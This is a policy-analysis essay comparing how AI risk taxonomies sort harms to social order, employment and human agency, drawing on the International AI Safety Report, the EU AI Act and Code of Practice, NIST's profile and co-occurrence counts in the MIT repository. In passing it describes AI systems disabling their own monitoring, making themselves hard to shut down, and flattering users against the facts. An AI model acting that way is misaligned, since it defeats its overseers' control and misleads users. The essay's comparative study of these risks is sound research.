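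Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic documents and sorted the large-scale risks in them into 13 categories. They use "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act's sense. None of the 13 is called social order, but at least six cover part of it:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and of public trust in institutions |
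| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, cultural norms and relationships |
| Economy | Shocks to the labour market, greater inequality, financial instability and exploitation |
| Power | Military, economic or political power concentrated in those who control AI |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |

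"Irreversible change" is the closest match for China's "traditional social order". Both cover slow changes in how people live, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Uuk and colleagues count a change as a harm only if it is negative and hard to undo, whereas the Chinese entry refers to a challenge to something traditional and stable. The smaller families in the earlier example might qualify under the Chinese wording, but they could qualify under Uuk and colleagues' wording only if a coder thought them a bad thing, and neither taxonomy has a rule for deciding that.

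Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk, separately from the risks themselves. One is "AI in totalitarian regimes", where surveillance and manipulation could help such a regime last. No category based on protecting state authority could include this harm, because it comes from a state so stable that nobody can challenge it.

Job automation is another of the 50 sources, but large effects on the labour market are also listed as risks, in the economy category.

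The taxonomy was a first version based on a rapid review, and Uuk and colleagues took no position on how plausible any of the risks were. Like the MIT repository, their review covers only work in English, so it too could miss Chinese ideas of social order.

### The case for each meaning

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In the 2026 framework, it appears as "safety" in the English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. National security and social stability therefore fit more naturally in a Chinese document on AI *anquan* than in an English one on AI safety.

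Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the official reasoning in a commentary on the regulator's website. According to Jiang, he argued that version 2.0 is meant to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as a bottom line. One reasonable version of the argument is that people plan their lives around work, family and school. If AI changes all of these within a few years, millions of people could suffer before anyone has adapted, and tests of individual products would not have revealed the danger. A government that will have to deal with the results has good reason to watch for them early. China also has an ageing population, which Sheehan and Singer mention among its current problems, and this may help explain why childbirth is on the list.

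One objection is that the state decides what stability requires, so the same term can cover a forged video that causes a panic and an accurate report that embarrasses a minister. This concern is practical because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. They also read the fear of AI escaping human control as partly a fear that it would escape the party's control.

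The liberal-democratic case starts from the fact that individual rights don't protect against every harm to society. Uuk and colleagues give the example of subtle manipulation in political messages, which could change the result of an election without violating anyone's rights. Fake content can likewise reduce general trust without directly harming any one person. A taxonomy that listed only harms to individuals would miss both. A category for democratic processes protects people's ability to find things out, disagree and replace their government, so peaceful opposition isn't a harm even when disruptive.

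Uuk and colleagues count the erosion of public trust in institutions as a harm, but an institution may not deserve the trust it has. If journalists used AI to search a million leaked documents and exposed a corrupt court, trust in the court would fall, and a coder who followed the wording literally would record a harm to democracy. A government that disliked the journalists could use that category against them. To keep the two meanings of social order apart, a taxonomy would have to count a loss of trust as a harm only if it came from deception or if the institution had deserved the trust.

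The two approaches agree on a good deal. Both treat mass job loss and loss of control as dangers to society as a whole, and both would count it as a harm if a foreign agency used thousands of AI-generated accounts to inflame an ethnic dispute. This would be cognitive warfare in the Chinese framework, sowing division in AIR 2024, and a risk to information, democracy or security in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy. The two approaches would probably disagree if the fake accounts belonged to the country's own government, or if the accounts were real and the people behind them had a genuine grievance.

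## How have official scientific assessments sorted these harms?

At the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The UK government also published a shorter discussion paper, *Frontier AI* (2023), for the summit. All four documents place job loss among harms to society, but they do not all put people handing decisions to AI systems under the same heading.

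None of these official assessments states a government's position. The UK government says its paper does not represent policy. Some 30 governments nominated experts to advise on the later report, but its independent writers had full discretion over the content, including the categories.

### The UK paper of 2023

The UK government paper sorts risks into "societal harms", "misuse", and "loss of control". Societal harms cover labour market disruption, bias, and a degraded information environment, in which people can't rely on what they read. Misuse covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and disinformation. False information can therefore fall under either societal harms or misuse, depending on intent, even if the damage to public trust is the same.

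Loss of control can happen in two ways. AI systems might actively seek influence, or people might hand it to them. The argument about handing over control goes roughly like this:

1. Organisations already use AI systems that cause unexpected harm, such as medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, often because the systems are cheaper than people or at least as effective.
2. As AI improves, competition gives organisations more reason to rely on it, and users tend to overestimate how reliable it is.
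3. The economy comes to depend on AI, so restoring human control becomes costly and perhaps risky.
4. AI systems steer society against its long-term interests, although no developer intended this.

Many people might see this happening and still find it hard to stop, as with climate change. Kulveit and colleagues later made the argument much more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The MIT repository instead classifies the same risk under loss of human agency and autonomy, which it defines to include delegated decisions. PromptRiskDB's copy of the MIT record, *Humans might increasingly hand over control to misaligned AI systems*, keeps the UK paper's heading, "Loss of control", as the original category. It also lists people as the cause and the harm as unintentional.

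The move still changes how the risk is presented. The UK paper treats it as one of two routes to an outcome that many experts fear could be permanent and catastrophic, while the repository classifies it as a problem of human-computer interaction. The repository's record quotes only the passage behind the first step, so it mentions faulty medical algorithms but not an economy that can no longer do without AI.

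### Three editions of one report

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim edition, replaced the UK paper's headings with malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both later editions kept these three categories but changed what they contain:

| Category | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
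| Malfunctions | Products that don't work as users expect; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | The same six | Labour market; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, after what the foreword calls extensive consultation. They say they dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Because the scope changed, the absence of privacy from the 2026 list doesn't show that experts had stopped worrying about it.

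Another reason for narrowing the scope was to complement the work of a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. That report, according to its subtitle, assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks and impacts, so its subject is broader than the safety report's.

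None of the three editions has a section on damage to institutions, trust or social cohesion. The UK paper gave the degraded information environment a separate heading, but the 2024 edition did not, and covered part of the subject under deliberate manipulation of public opinion. The 2026 edition discusses poor information again, as a threat to individual autonomy. China nominated an expert to advise on every edition, but their lists include nothing like the "traditional social order" in China's own framework.

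### The labour market stays where it was

Labour is the only subject that all three editions of the *International AI Safety Report* place under systemic risks, but its treatment has changed. The January 2025 edition gives strong evidence that losing a job is itself a harm. Workers who lose their jobs involuntarily can earn 5% to 30% less for up to 20 years, even after finding new work. Their risk of dying rises by 50% to 100% in the first year.

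In 2026, Bengio and colleagues put more weight on the view that job displacement is an economic adjustment. They write that earlier waves of automation caused significant hardship for displaced workers, followed by strong gains in real wages for many workers in the longer term. They also renamed the section from "labour market risks" to "labour market impacts", which fits this view.

But a changed heading is only weak evidence of a changed view, and the 2026 edition does report signs of harm. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but others found that since late 2022 employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations.

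The January 2025 edition also discusses "worker autonomy" in its labour section, where it describes algorithmic management in places such as warehouses and call centres. In the 2026 edition, the labour section concentrates on jobs, pay and inequality, while the new autonomy section is mostly about skills, trust in AI and chatbots. Algorithmic control over a warehouse worker's pace does not clearly fit in either section.

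### Handing decisions to AI

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide which emergency patients doctors see first. After a year, the nurses no longer check its decisions. The four documents and the MIT repository would probably classify this as follows:

| Source | Category | Role of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper, 2023 | Loss of control | One of two ways to lose control |
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Malfunctions | Makes loss of control more likely |
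| Full edition, January 2025 | Malfunctions | "Passive" loss of control |
| Full edition, February 2026 | Systemic risks | Partly covered under human autonomy |
| MIT repository | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy |

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI treats delegating tasks and decisions to AI as a risk factor. Relying too much on AI agents would make them harder to oversee, and using them in government, military or judicial decisions would raise concerns about AI's influence on society.

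The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* again treats delegation as a type of loss of control, which it calls passive. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The hospital fits this definition. In active loss of control, an AI system itself undermines human control, for example by making itself difficult to shut down. The rest of the report's section covers active loss of control, partly because researchers had studied the passive kind very little.

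In 2026, Bengio and colleagues limited their section on loss of control to active scenarios. They noted in a footnote that their section on human autonomy partly discusses scenarios similar to passive loss of control.

### What the autonomy section covers

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and divide it into three parts. A person has authenticity if their values and motives are their own, and agency if they are able and free to act on their choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. The main evidence in the section includes:

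| Subject | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Clinicians' performance after a hospital introduced AI support | After three months, their ability to detect tumours without AI was 6% lower |
| Skills | A study of 666 people | Heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on critical thinking |
| Automation bias (trusting automated output too much) | A randomised experiment with 2,784 people doing an annotation task | People corrected fewer AI errors when it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI |
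| Emotional dependence | OpenAI's data on ChatGPT users | About 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment |
| Mental health | OpenAI's data on ChatGPT users | About 0.07% of weekly users showed signs consistent with a crisis such as psychosis or mania |

The clinicians' result is the most worrying for anyone who hopes people can take over when an AI system fails. But a decline after a new tool arrives doesn't by itself show that the tool caused it. The study of 666 people has a similar weakness, because people who already disliked thinking hard may use AI more.

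ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so 0.07% is roughly 490,000 people. That many people in crisis matters whatever the cause, but the figure doesn't show that chatbots made anyone ill. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition.

The evidence on AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships, is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness and less contact with other people, some find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity.

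Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, although the category is called systemic. In the safety report, "systemic" refers to the cause of the harm (widespread use of AI), and the harm itself can fall on one person. Bengio and colleagues consider whether many small losses of autonomy could add up to damage to society, but they call this highly speculative.

The foreword and introduction explain why the 2026 edition dropped subjects but not why it added autonomy. One likely reason is that the problem had become more visible. Some companion apps had reached tens of millions of users, and ChatGPT's weekly users had more than tripled in a year.

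The choice of writers may have mattered too. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. But this can't be the whole explanation. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the papers on enfeeblement, was in the writing group for both earlier editions, and neither edition had a section on autonomy.

### Malfunction or systemic risk?

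The 2026 edition defines malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. This includes active loss of control, such as an AI system disabling its own monitoring against its developers' wishes, but excludes most loss of autonomy. If nurses stop checking a hospital's AI system that ranks patients exactly as designed, nothing has malfunctioned. The 2026 edition therefore has a better category for passive loss of control than the 2025 edition did.

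The distinction works less well for flattery. AI systems often give answers that match a user's beliefs rather than the facts, and training on users' feedback may encourage this. Developers did not intend this harmful behaviour, so it would count as a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues discuss it under autonomy, because flattery makes it harder for people to reach informed decisions, and also under manipulation, which is a malicious use.

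Loss of control can also result from a deliberate act rather than a malfunction. Someone might instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they think humans should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss this possibility under loss of control, although their definition of malicious use (deliberately using AI to cause harm) would cover at least the cases motivated by malice.

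The two risks can also cause each other. Users who become attached to a chatbot may want to free it from restrictions, which could help a dangerous system escape control. People whose judgement has weakened may be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. If the hospital's system began to rank patients wrongly, nurses who had stopped checking it a year earlier might not notice, and the harm would come from both a malfunction and a loss of skill.

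The same evidence can appear under several categories of harm. In one experiment, about 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an AI system that favoured one side, and their own opinions moved towards that side. The UK government cites the experiment under loss of control, as an early sign that AI could manipulate people. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment under malicious use as evidence of manipulation, reporting that opinions shifted by 13 percentage points and that fewer than 30% of participants noticed the bias. They also cite it under systemic risks as evidence of automation bias.

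Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive and can overlap, so overlaps like these are not errors. The gap between the categories is a bigger problem. The 2025 edition warned that competition could push companies and governments to delegate more decisions than they would otherwise choose to. The 2026 edition leaves passive scenarios out of its section on loss of control, and its section on autonomy is mainly about individuals. Of the four senses of lost agency, it therefore covers manipulation and dependence well, delegation by organisations much less, and collective disempowerment hardly at all.

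### Sorting by who is vulnerable

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 United Nations report, groups risks by who or what is vulnerable to them, so there is no need to decide whether a harm is a malfunction. At the hospital, patients are vulnerable to a wrong ranking whether the system failed, someone tampered with it or the nurses stopped checking. The nurses could also lose their skills, and the hospital could lose the public's trust.

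A government deciding whom to protect might find grouping harms by vulnerability more useful than a list of causes. An engineer would find it less useful, because knowing that patients are at risk isn't enough to decide whether to repair the system, secure it or retrain the staff. This grouping also has its own overlaps. A chatbot that covertly changes how a million people vote harms both individuals, who lose a free choice, and society, which loses a fair election.

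## How do the EU and US frameworks sort these harms?

The EU's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use and sets extra duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The main US framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for organisations. Neither has a category for loss of human agency or for jobs lost to AI, but parts of both harms appear under headings such as manipulation, employment decisions and "Human-AI Configuration".

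### Two official meanings of "systemic risk"

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, break the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65), into three conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
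- The impact can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, systemic risks are those that come from widespread use of AI, however advanced the model is. Each of these invented cases is systemic in only one of the two senses:

| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
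| One of the most advanced models helps attackers shut down power grids | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| One of the most advanced models disables its own monitoring | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Insurers replace thousands of clerks with small, cheap models | Systemic risk | Probably not a systemic risk |
| Users of a companion app built on a small model become dependent on it | Systemic risk | Probably not a systemic risk |

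Overlapping groups of experts use the two meanings. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with this part of the Act. The working groups had to use the meaning in the law.

What the EU counts as a systemic risk also changes as AI improves, because "high-impact" is relative to the most advanced models. If only those models could do the clerks' work, the job losses might count as a systemic risk. Once cheap models could do it too, the losses might no longer count, although just as many clerks would be out of work.

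### Autonomy and work in the AI Act

The Act addresses autonomy in two main places. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a system leads people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A shopping assistant that tricks someone into buying a slightly more expensive product interferes with a free choice, but the harm is too small for the ban to apply.

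The EU AI Act also addresses human autonomy through its rules on human oversight. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can override the output or stop the system, and so that overseers are aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. These rules address delegation and dependence, although their stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act treats a person's ability to decide as a safeguard against other harms, and doesn't name losing that ability as a harm.

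Work enters through the list of high-risk uses, which includes decisions about workers and job applicants. Suppose a bank has a call centre with 500 staff:

| What the bank does with AI | How the Act treats it |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Monitors and evaluates staff | High-risk |
| Picks ten people to dismiss | High-risk |
| Replaces all 500 people with a chatbot | Not high-risk as an employment matter, though callers must know that they are talking to AI |

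The Act can therefore impose more duties for dismissing ten people than for dismissing 500. Only the smaller dismissal involves a choice between workers, which could be unfair. Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy uses similar reasoning to separate biased hiring from technological unemployment.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the amendments as technical changes meant to simplify EU digital law, so the Act probably still sorts harms this way. But the Act also allows changes to its list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, which are quicker to adopt than a new law, so a use that displaces workers could in principle be added.

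### What the Code of Practice covers

The Code is optional. Its parts on transparency and copyright are for companies that make general-purpose models of any kind, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a company can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four "specified" risks:

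- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions

Manipulation is the only listed risk close to loss of agency, and it counts only when it affects many people or high-level decision-makers. A chatbot that talked one user into a bad loan would not count, but one that did the same to a million users, or that misled a finance minister, might. Loss of control here means that people lose power over a model. A hospital whose nurses have stopped checking an AI system's decisions would not qualify, because it could still shut the system down at any time.

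Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in roughly three steps:

1. List the risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
2. Compare each one with the three conditions in the Act's definition, and consider features such as how quickly the harm could happen and how hard it would be to reverse.
3. For those that qualify, write scenarios of how the harm could come about, analyse them and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

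For the first step, Samwald and colleagues give examples that signatories must draw on. These include economic security, democratic processes, public mental health and concentration of power, but not human agency or employment. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) notes that recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, also includes economic security among its examples.

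A company could list mass unemployment as a threat to economic security. The risk would then have to pass the second step, and that case is easier to make for a model that can do an accountant's whole job than for one that drafts emails about as well as its cheaper rivals. The company is judging its own product, whose main selling point may be that it does people's work. If the company decided that the risk qualified, it would have to determine how much unemployment was acceptable, and few companies would want to put that in writing.

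The list could also include loss of agency, since the examples are not exhaustive and "society as a whole" is broad. But a company that omitted it could point out that nobody had named it.

### Human agency disappears between drafts

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code, from November 2024, named six main types of systemic risk. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists them as cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code*, persuasion and manipulation included a loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge, both of which resemble the harms to social order in other taxonomies.

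The EU's AI Office then surveyed participants on which risks to add (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). The next version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had a shorter main list but a longer list of additional risks to consider. The additional list ended with an entry for any other risk with large-scale negative effects on things such as "economic stability" or "human agency".

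Two months before the Code was due, the working groups published Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which no longer mentioned human agency among the risks. The relevant entries changed as follows:

| Risk | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Discrimination | Main list, if large-scale and illegal | Other risks | Other risks |
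| Democratic processes | Other risks | Other risks | Other risks |
| Economic harm | Other risks, as "economic stability" | Other risks, as "financial system stability" | Other risks, as "economic security" |
| Human agency | Other risks | Absent | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Other risks |
| Public mental health | Absent | Absent | Other risks |
| Job loss | Absent | Absent | Absent |

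The change from "economic" to "financial" stability may have excluded mass job loss. If a third of office workers lost their jobs but the banks stayed sound, the economy would be unstable in an obvious sense, but the financial system might not be. The final Code uses "economic security", which is broad enough to include such job losses again.

The third draft explains that its drafters shortened the main list because they thought some serious risks were better handled by other parts of the AI Act or by other EU laws on data protection and online platforms. This explains why discrimination moved, but not why human agency disappeared, since agency was not on the main list in the second draft.

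Human agency may have been dropped because of how the drafters rebuilt the list of other risks. They based the new list on the headings in Article 3(65), with a few examples under each. Human agency isn't one of those headings, so it could have been included only as an example. It would also have fit poorly with the criteria in the second draft, which favoured risks that a model's developer can assess. Before release, a developer can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not whether a society will still be making its own decisions in ten years.

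That doesn't explain why the final list includes concentration of power, which is just as hard to test for. Concentration of power is at least a more familiar political concern, and it is easier to say who would be responsible for it.

### Objections to the lists

The third draft drew criticism from CDT, a digital rights group, for making risks to fundamental rights optional. Under that draft, a company had to assess a risk outside the main list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes roughly this argument:

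1. A model already has to meet a technical threshold before these rules apply to it. Requiring each risk to arise from the model's most advanced capabilities adds a second test.
2. Scale can do as much damage as sophistication, because many products may rely on the same model and have the same flaws.
3. Other laws leave gaps. The EU's rules on risk assessment by online platforms, for example, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
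4. Discrimination can pass the second test anyway. Research on dialect found that larger models could be more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understood it better.

The drafters could fairly reply that the second test comes from the Act, since Article 3(65) includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". CDT's point about scale is stronger as an argument about what the law should cover than as a reading of what it does cover. (CDT also complains that the draft leaves out environmental risks altogether, but the draft lists them among the other risks.)

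In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a related criticism of the first draft. It thought the main list concentrated on remote dangers and missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, careless commercial use. One of its examples was a model marketed as able to summarise a person's history well enough to decide on unemployment benefits. If officials relied on that summary, claimants could lose their say in the decision, which is a loss of agency through delegation.

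Hugging Face also suspected that the list reflected what large developers already tracked. The second draft partly supports this, because one of its criteria was that existing work, including work by developers, had shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. Hugging Face's description of loss of control as speculative is less convincing now, because models have become far more capable since it was written in December 2024.

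Neither CDT nor Hugging Face mentions human agency or job loss in these pieces. But both want the Code to cover harms from very widespread use of AI, which is close to the safety report's definition of "systemic". If the Code had covered such harms, it would have been much easier to argue that mass unemployment and widespread dependence on AI belonged on a company's list.

### NIST's framework and its twelve risks

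NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, groups harms by who or what suffers them:

| Harm to | Examples |
|---|---|
| People | Loss of rights, safety or economic opportunity; discrimination against a group; damage to democratic participation or access to education |
| Organisations | Disrupted operations, lost money, damaged reputation |
| Ecosystems | Damage to the financial system, supply chains or the natural environment |

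Harms to people would include a clerk losing a job to AI, which is a lost economic opportunity, and interference in an election, which damages democratic participation. There is no separate entry for agency.

The companion document for generative AI shares the framework's main title and is usually known as the Generative AI Profile. In this profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. A footnote suggests one way to group them, partly taken from the interim edition of the international safety report:

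| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks | Confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; harmful bias or homogenization; value chain and component integration |
| Misuse by humans | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities; data privacy; Human-AI Configuration; information integrity; information security; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
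| Ecosystem or societal risks, also called systemic risks | Data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

Privacy appears in all three groups. None of the twelve risks concerns work, so the systemic group leaves it out, although the interim report included labour among systemic risks. Information integrity is under misuse, even though NIST's description of it includes falsehoods that nobody intended to spread. NIST warns that these falsehoods can erode public trust in genuine evidence, so information integrity is the closest of the twelve risks to a harm to social order.

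### What "Human-AI Configuration" means

NIST's Human-AI Configuration category covers cases where people and AI systems work together badly, such as when people treat a system as human, rely on it or defer to it too much, or become emotionally entangled with it. The category also includes cases where experts distrust a system without good reason and miss its benefits.

The MIT repository's coders found overreliance in the profile but neither loss of agency nor harm to employment. The text supports them on agency, because NIST's list under Human-AI Configuration is almost the same as the definition of overreliance that Slattery and colleagues use. NIST is concerned with whether people trust AI to the right degree. A doctor who refuses to use a good diagnostic tool keeps full control over her decisions, but her refusal would still be a problem under this category. A crosswalk that matched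 the category to loss of agency would therefore make a jingle error.

NIST hints at lost agency elsewhere in the profile, where it mentions "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations use the same model for important decisions such as hiring and lending. If every bank in a city used one model, an applicant it wrongly rejected could not get a loan from any of them. NIST presents this as a problem of many systems failing together, and mentions it in the introduction to the risks rather than as one of the twelve.

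Grouping Human-AI Configuration under misuse is odd. If nurses gradually stop checking a system that is nearly always right, calling this "misuse by humans" blames them, although the system's design and the hospital's staffing may have contributed at least as much. The EU's rules on human oversight give developers part of that responsibility.

### Work is in the text but not on the list

The MIT coders are right about how the twelve risks treat employment, but NIST does discuss labour markets in its introduction. It gives effects on labour markets and creative economies as examples of "ecosystem" risks, which extend beyond a single system or organisation. This use of "ecosystem" is broader than the 2023 framework's, and it changes job loss from a harm to people to a risk for the ecosystem. The repository's coders copied out categories and subcategories, so a passing example like this would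 not have become an entry.

NIST doesn't explain why work is missing from the list. It limits the profile to risks with existing evidence, and notes that few studies had looked at the effect of generative AI, rather than AI in general, on labour markets. The shortage of studies is a plausible reason for leaving out job loss in July 2024, but it would be a weaker one now, since the 2026 safety report cites several studies of employment since late 2022.

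The profile's origins also do not easily explain how it treats harm to workers. NIST wrote it in response to the US executive order of October 2023, which covered harm to workers and was the source of all four of AIR 2024's risks to them. But NIST's task under the order was to write a companion on generative AI. The public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents.

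Job loss would fit NIST's own idea of harm quite well. When discussing unequal treatment, NIST uses examples in which someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system, because these are unambiguous harms. A clerk who loses a job to AI and cannot find another is worse off in this way.

### Revisions since 2024

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but Leung (2026), in *NIST AI 600-1*, describes the profile as still active in April 2026. An unsigned reference page, also titled *NIST AI 600-1*, reports that the text had not changed since July 2024 and that NIST had announced no extension for AI agents. The page also describes a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after release, which identified human factors as the biggest blind spot. Organisations are therefore poorly equipped to observe overreliance, the part of lost agency that NIST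 covers best.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the 2023 framework. Applying the same instruction to the profile would affect its entries on information integrity, bias and the environment. It would add nothing on work or agency, and it could remove much of the profile's material on public trust.

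## How far do the categories overlap when measured?

Reading taxonomies side by side shows how their categories differ, but not how often they overlap. Researchers can measure overlap by counting how often two harms appear in the same documents, or by mapping one taxonomy onto another in a crosswalk. Counting covers many documents quickly, while a crosswalk compares the meanings of the categories more directly.

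### Loss of agency and job loss in 72 documents

Slattery and colleagues publish a table that marks which of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains each document covers. Two of the 74 documents had no risks that the team could code by kind of harm, which leaves 72. The marks for loss of agency and for employment harm (the subdomain for inequality and employment quality) add up as follows:

| | Employment harm | No employment harm | Total |
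|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of agency | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| No loss of agency | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| Total | 31 | 41 | 72 |

(These totals are 35% and 43% of the documents. Slattery and colleagues' own percentages, 34% and 44%, differ slightly from their table.)

Whether 18 is a high number depends on how many shared documents chance would produce. Employment harm appears in 31 of the 72 documents. If authors included it without any regard to loss of agency, it would appear in the same proportion of the 25 documents on loss of agency:

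25 × 31 ÷ 72 = 10.8

The actual number is about seven higher. Shuffling the marks at random would usually give between 9 and 13, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Pair of harms | Documents with each | Documents with both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of agency and employment harm | 25 and 31 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Loss of agency and overreliance | 25 and 24 | 11 | 8.3 |
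| Loss of agency and loss of consensus reality | 25 and 12 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Overreliance and employment harm | 24 and 31 | 20 | 10.3 |

The MIT repository puts loss of agency and overreliance in the same domain, human-computer interaction, but their link is the weakest of the four pairs. Random shuffling would produce a gap that small fairly often. Loss of agency is linked much more strongly to loss of consensus reality, which is in the misinformation domain. Of the 24 documents that include overreliance, 20 also include employment harm.

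### Long lists contain everything

One document in the table covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, so most pairs of harms appear together in it. Documents this broad create overlap even between unrelated harms. Documents that include loss of agency cover about 11 subdomains on average, and the others cover about 7.

A rough correction is to compare long lists only with long lists, and short lists only with short ones. For loss of agency and employment harm, the result is:

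| Subdomains covered | Documents | Loss of agency | Employment harm | Both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more | 27 | 14 | 21 | 12 | 10.9 |
| Nine or fewer | 45 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 2.4 |

The overlap is close to chance among the long lists but more than double chance among the short ones, where authors had to be selective. The two expected figures add up to 13.3, so list length explains part of the overlap but probably not all of it.

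The same correction removes the link between loss of agency and overreliance, because it raises their expected overlap to 10.8, almost exactly the real figure of 11. For loss of agency and loss of consensus reality, the expected figure rises only to 5.1, and the real figure is 10. For overreliance and employment harm, it rises to 15.3, against 20. Drawing the line at nine subdomains instead of ten barely changes the results for loss of agency. (The correction is slightly too strong, because a document with both harms already has two of the marks it needs to count as long.)

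Loss of agency and loss of consensus reality may go together because the same kind of author worries about both. All four of the shorter lists that include loss of consensus reality also include loss of agency. Two of the four are Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper on existential risk and the UK government's paper for the Bletchley summit, which both cover how AI could damage a whole society over many years. Neither includes overreliance. Weidinger and colleagues' three taxonomies and the NIST profile, which deal with language models and generative AI, include overreliance but not loss of agency.

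### Why appearing together doesn't mean being the same

Two harms that authors see as separate but connected may often appear in the same document, while two names for one harm may rarely do so. Similarly, a shopping list often has both bread and butter, but almost never both aubergines and eggplants, because they are the same thing.

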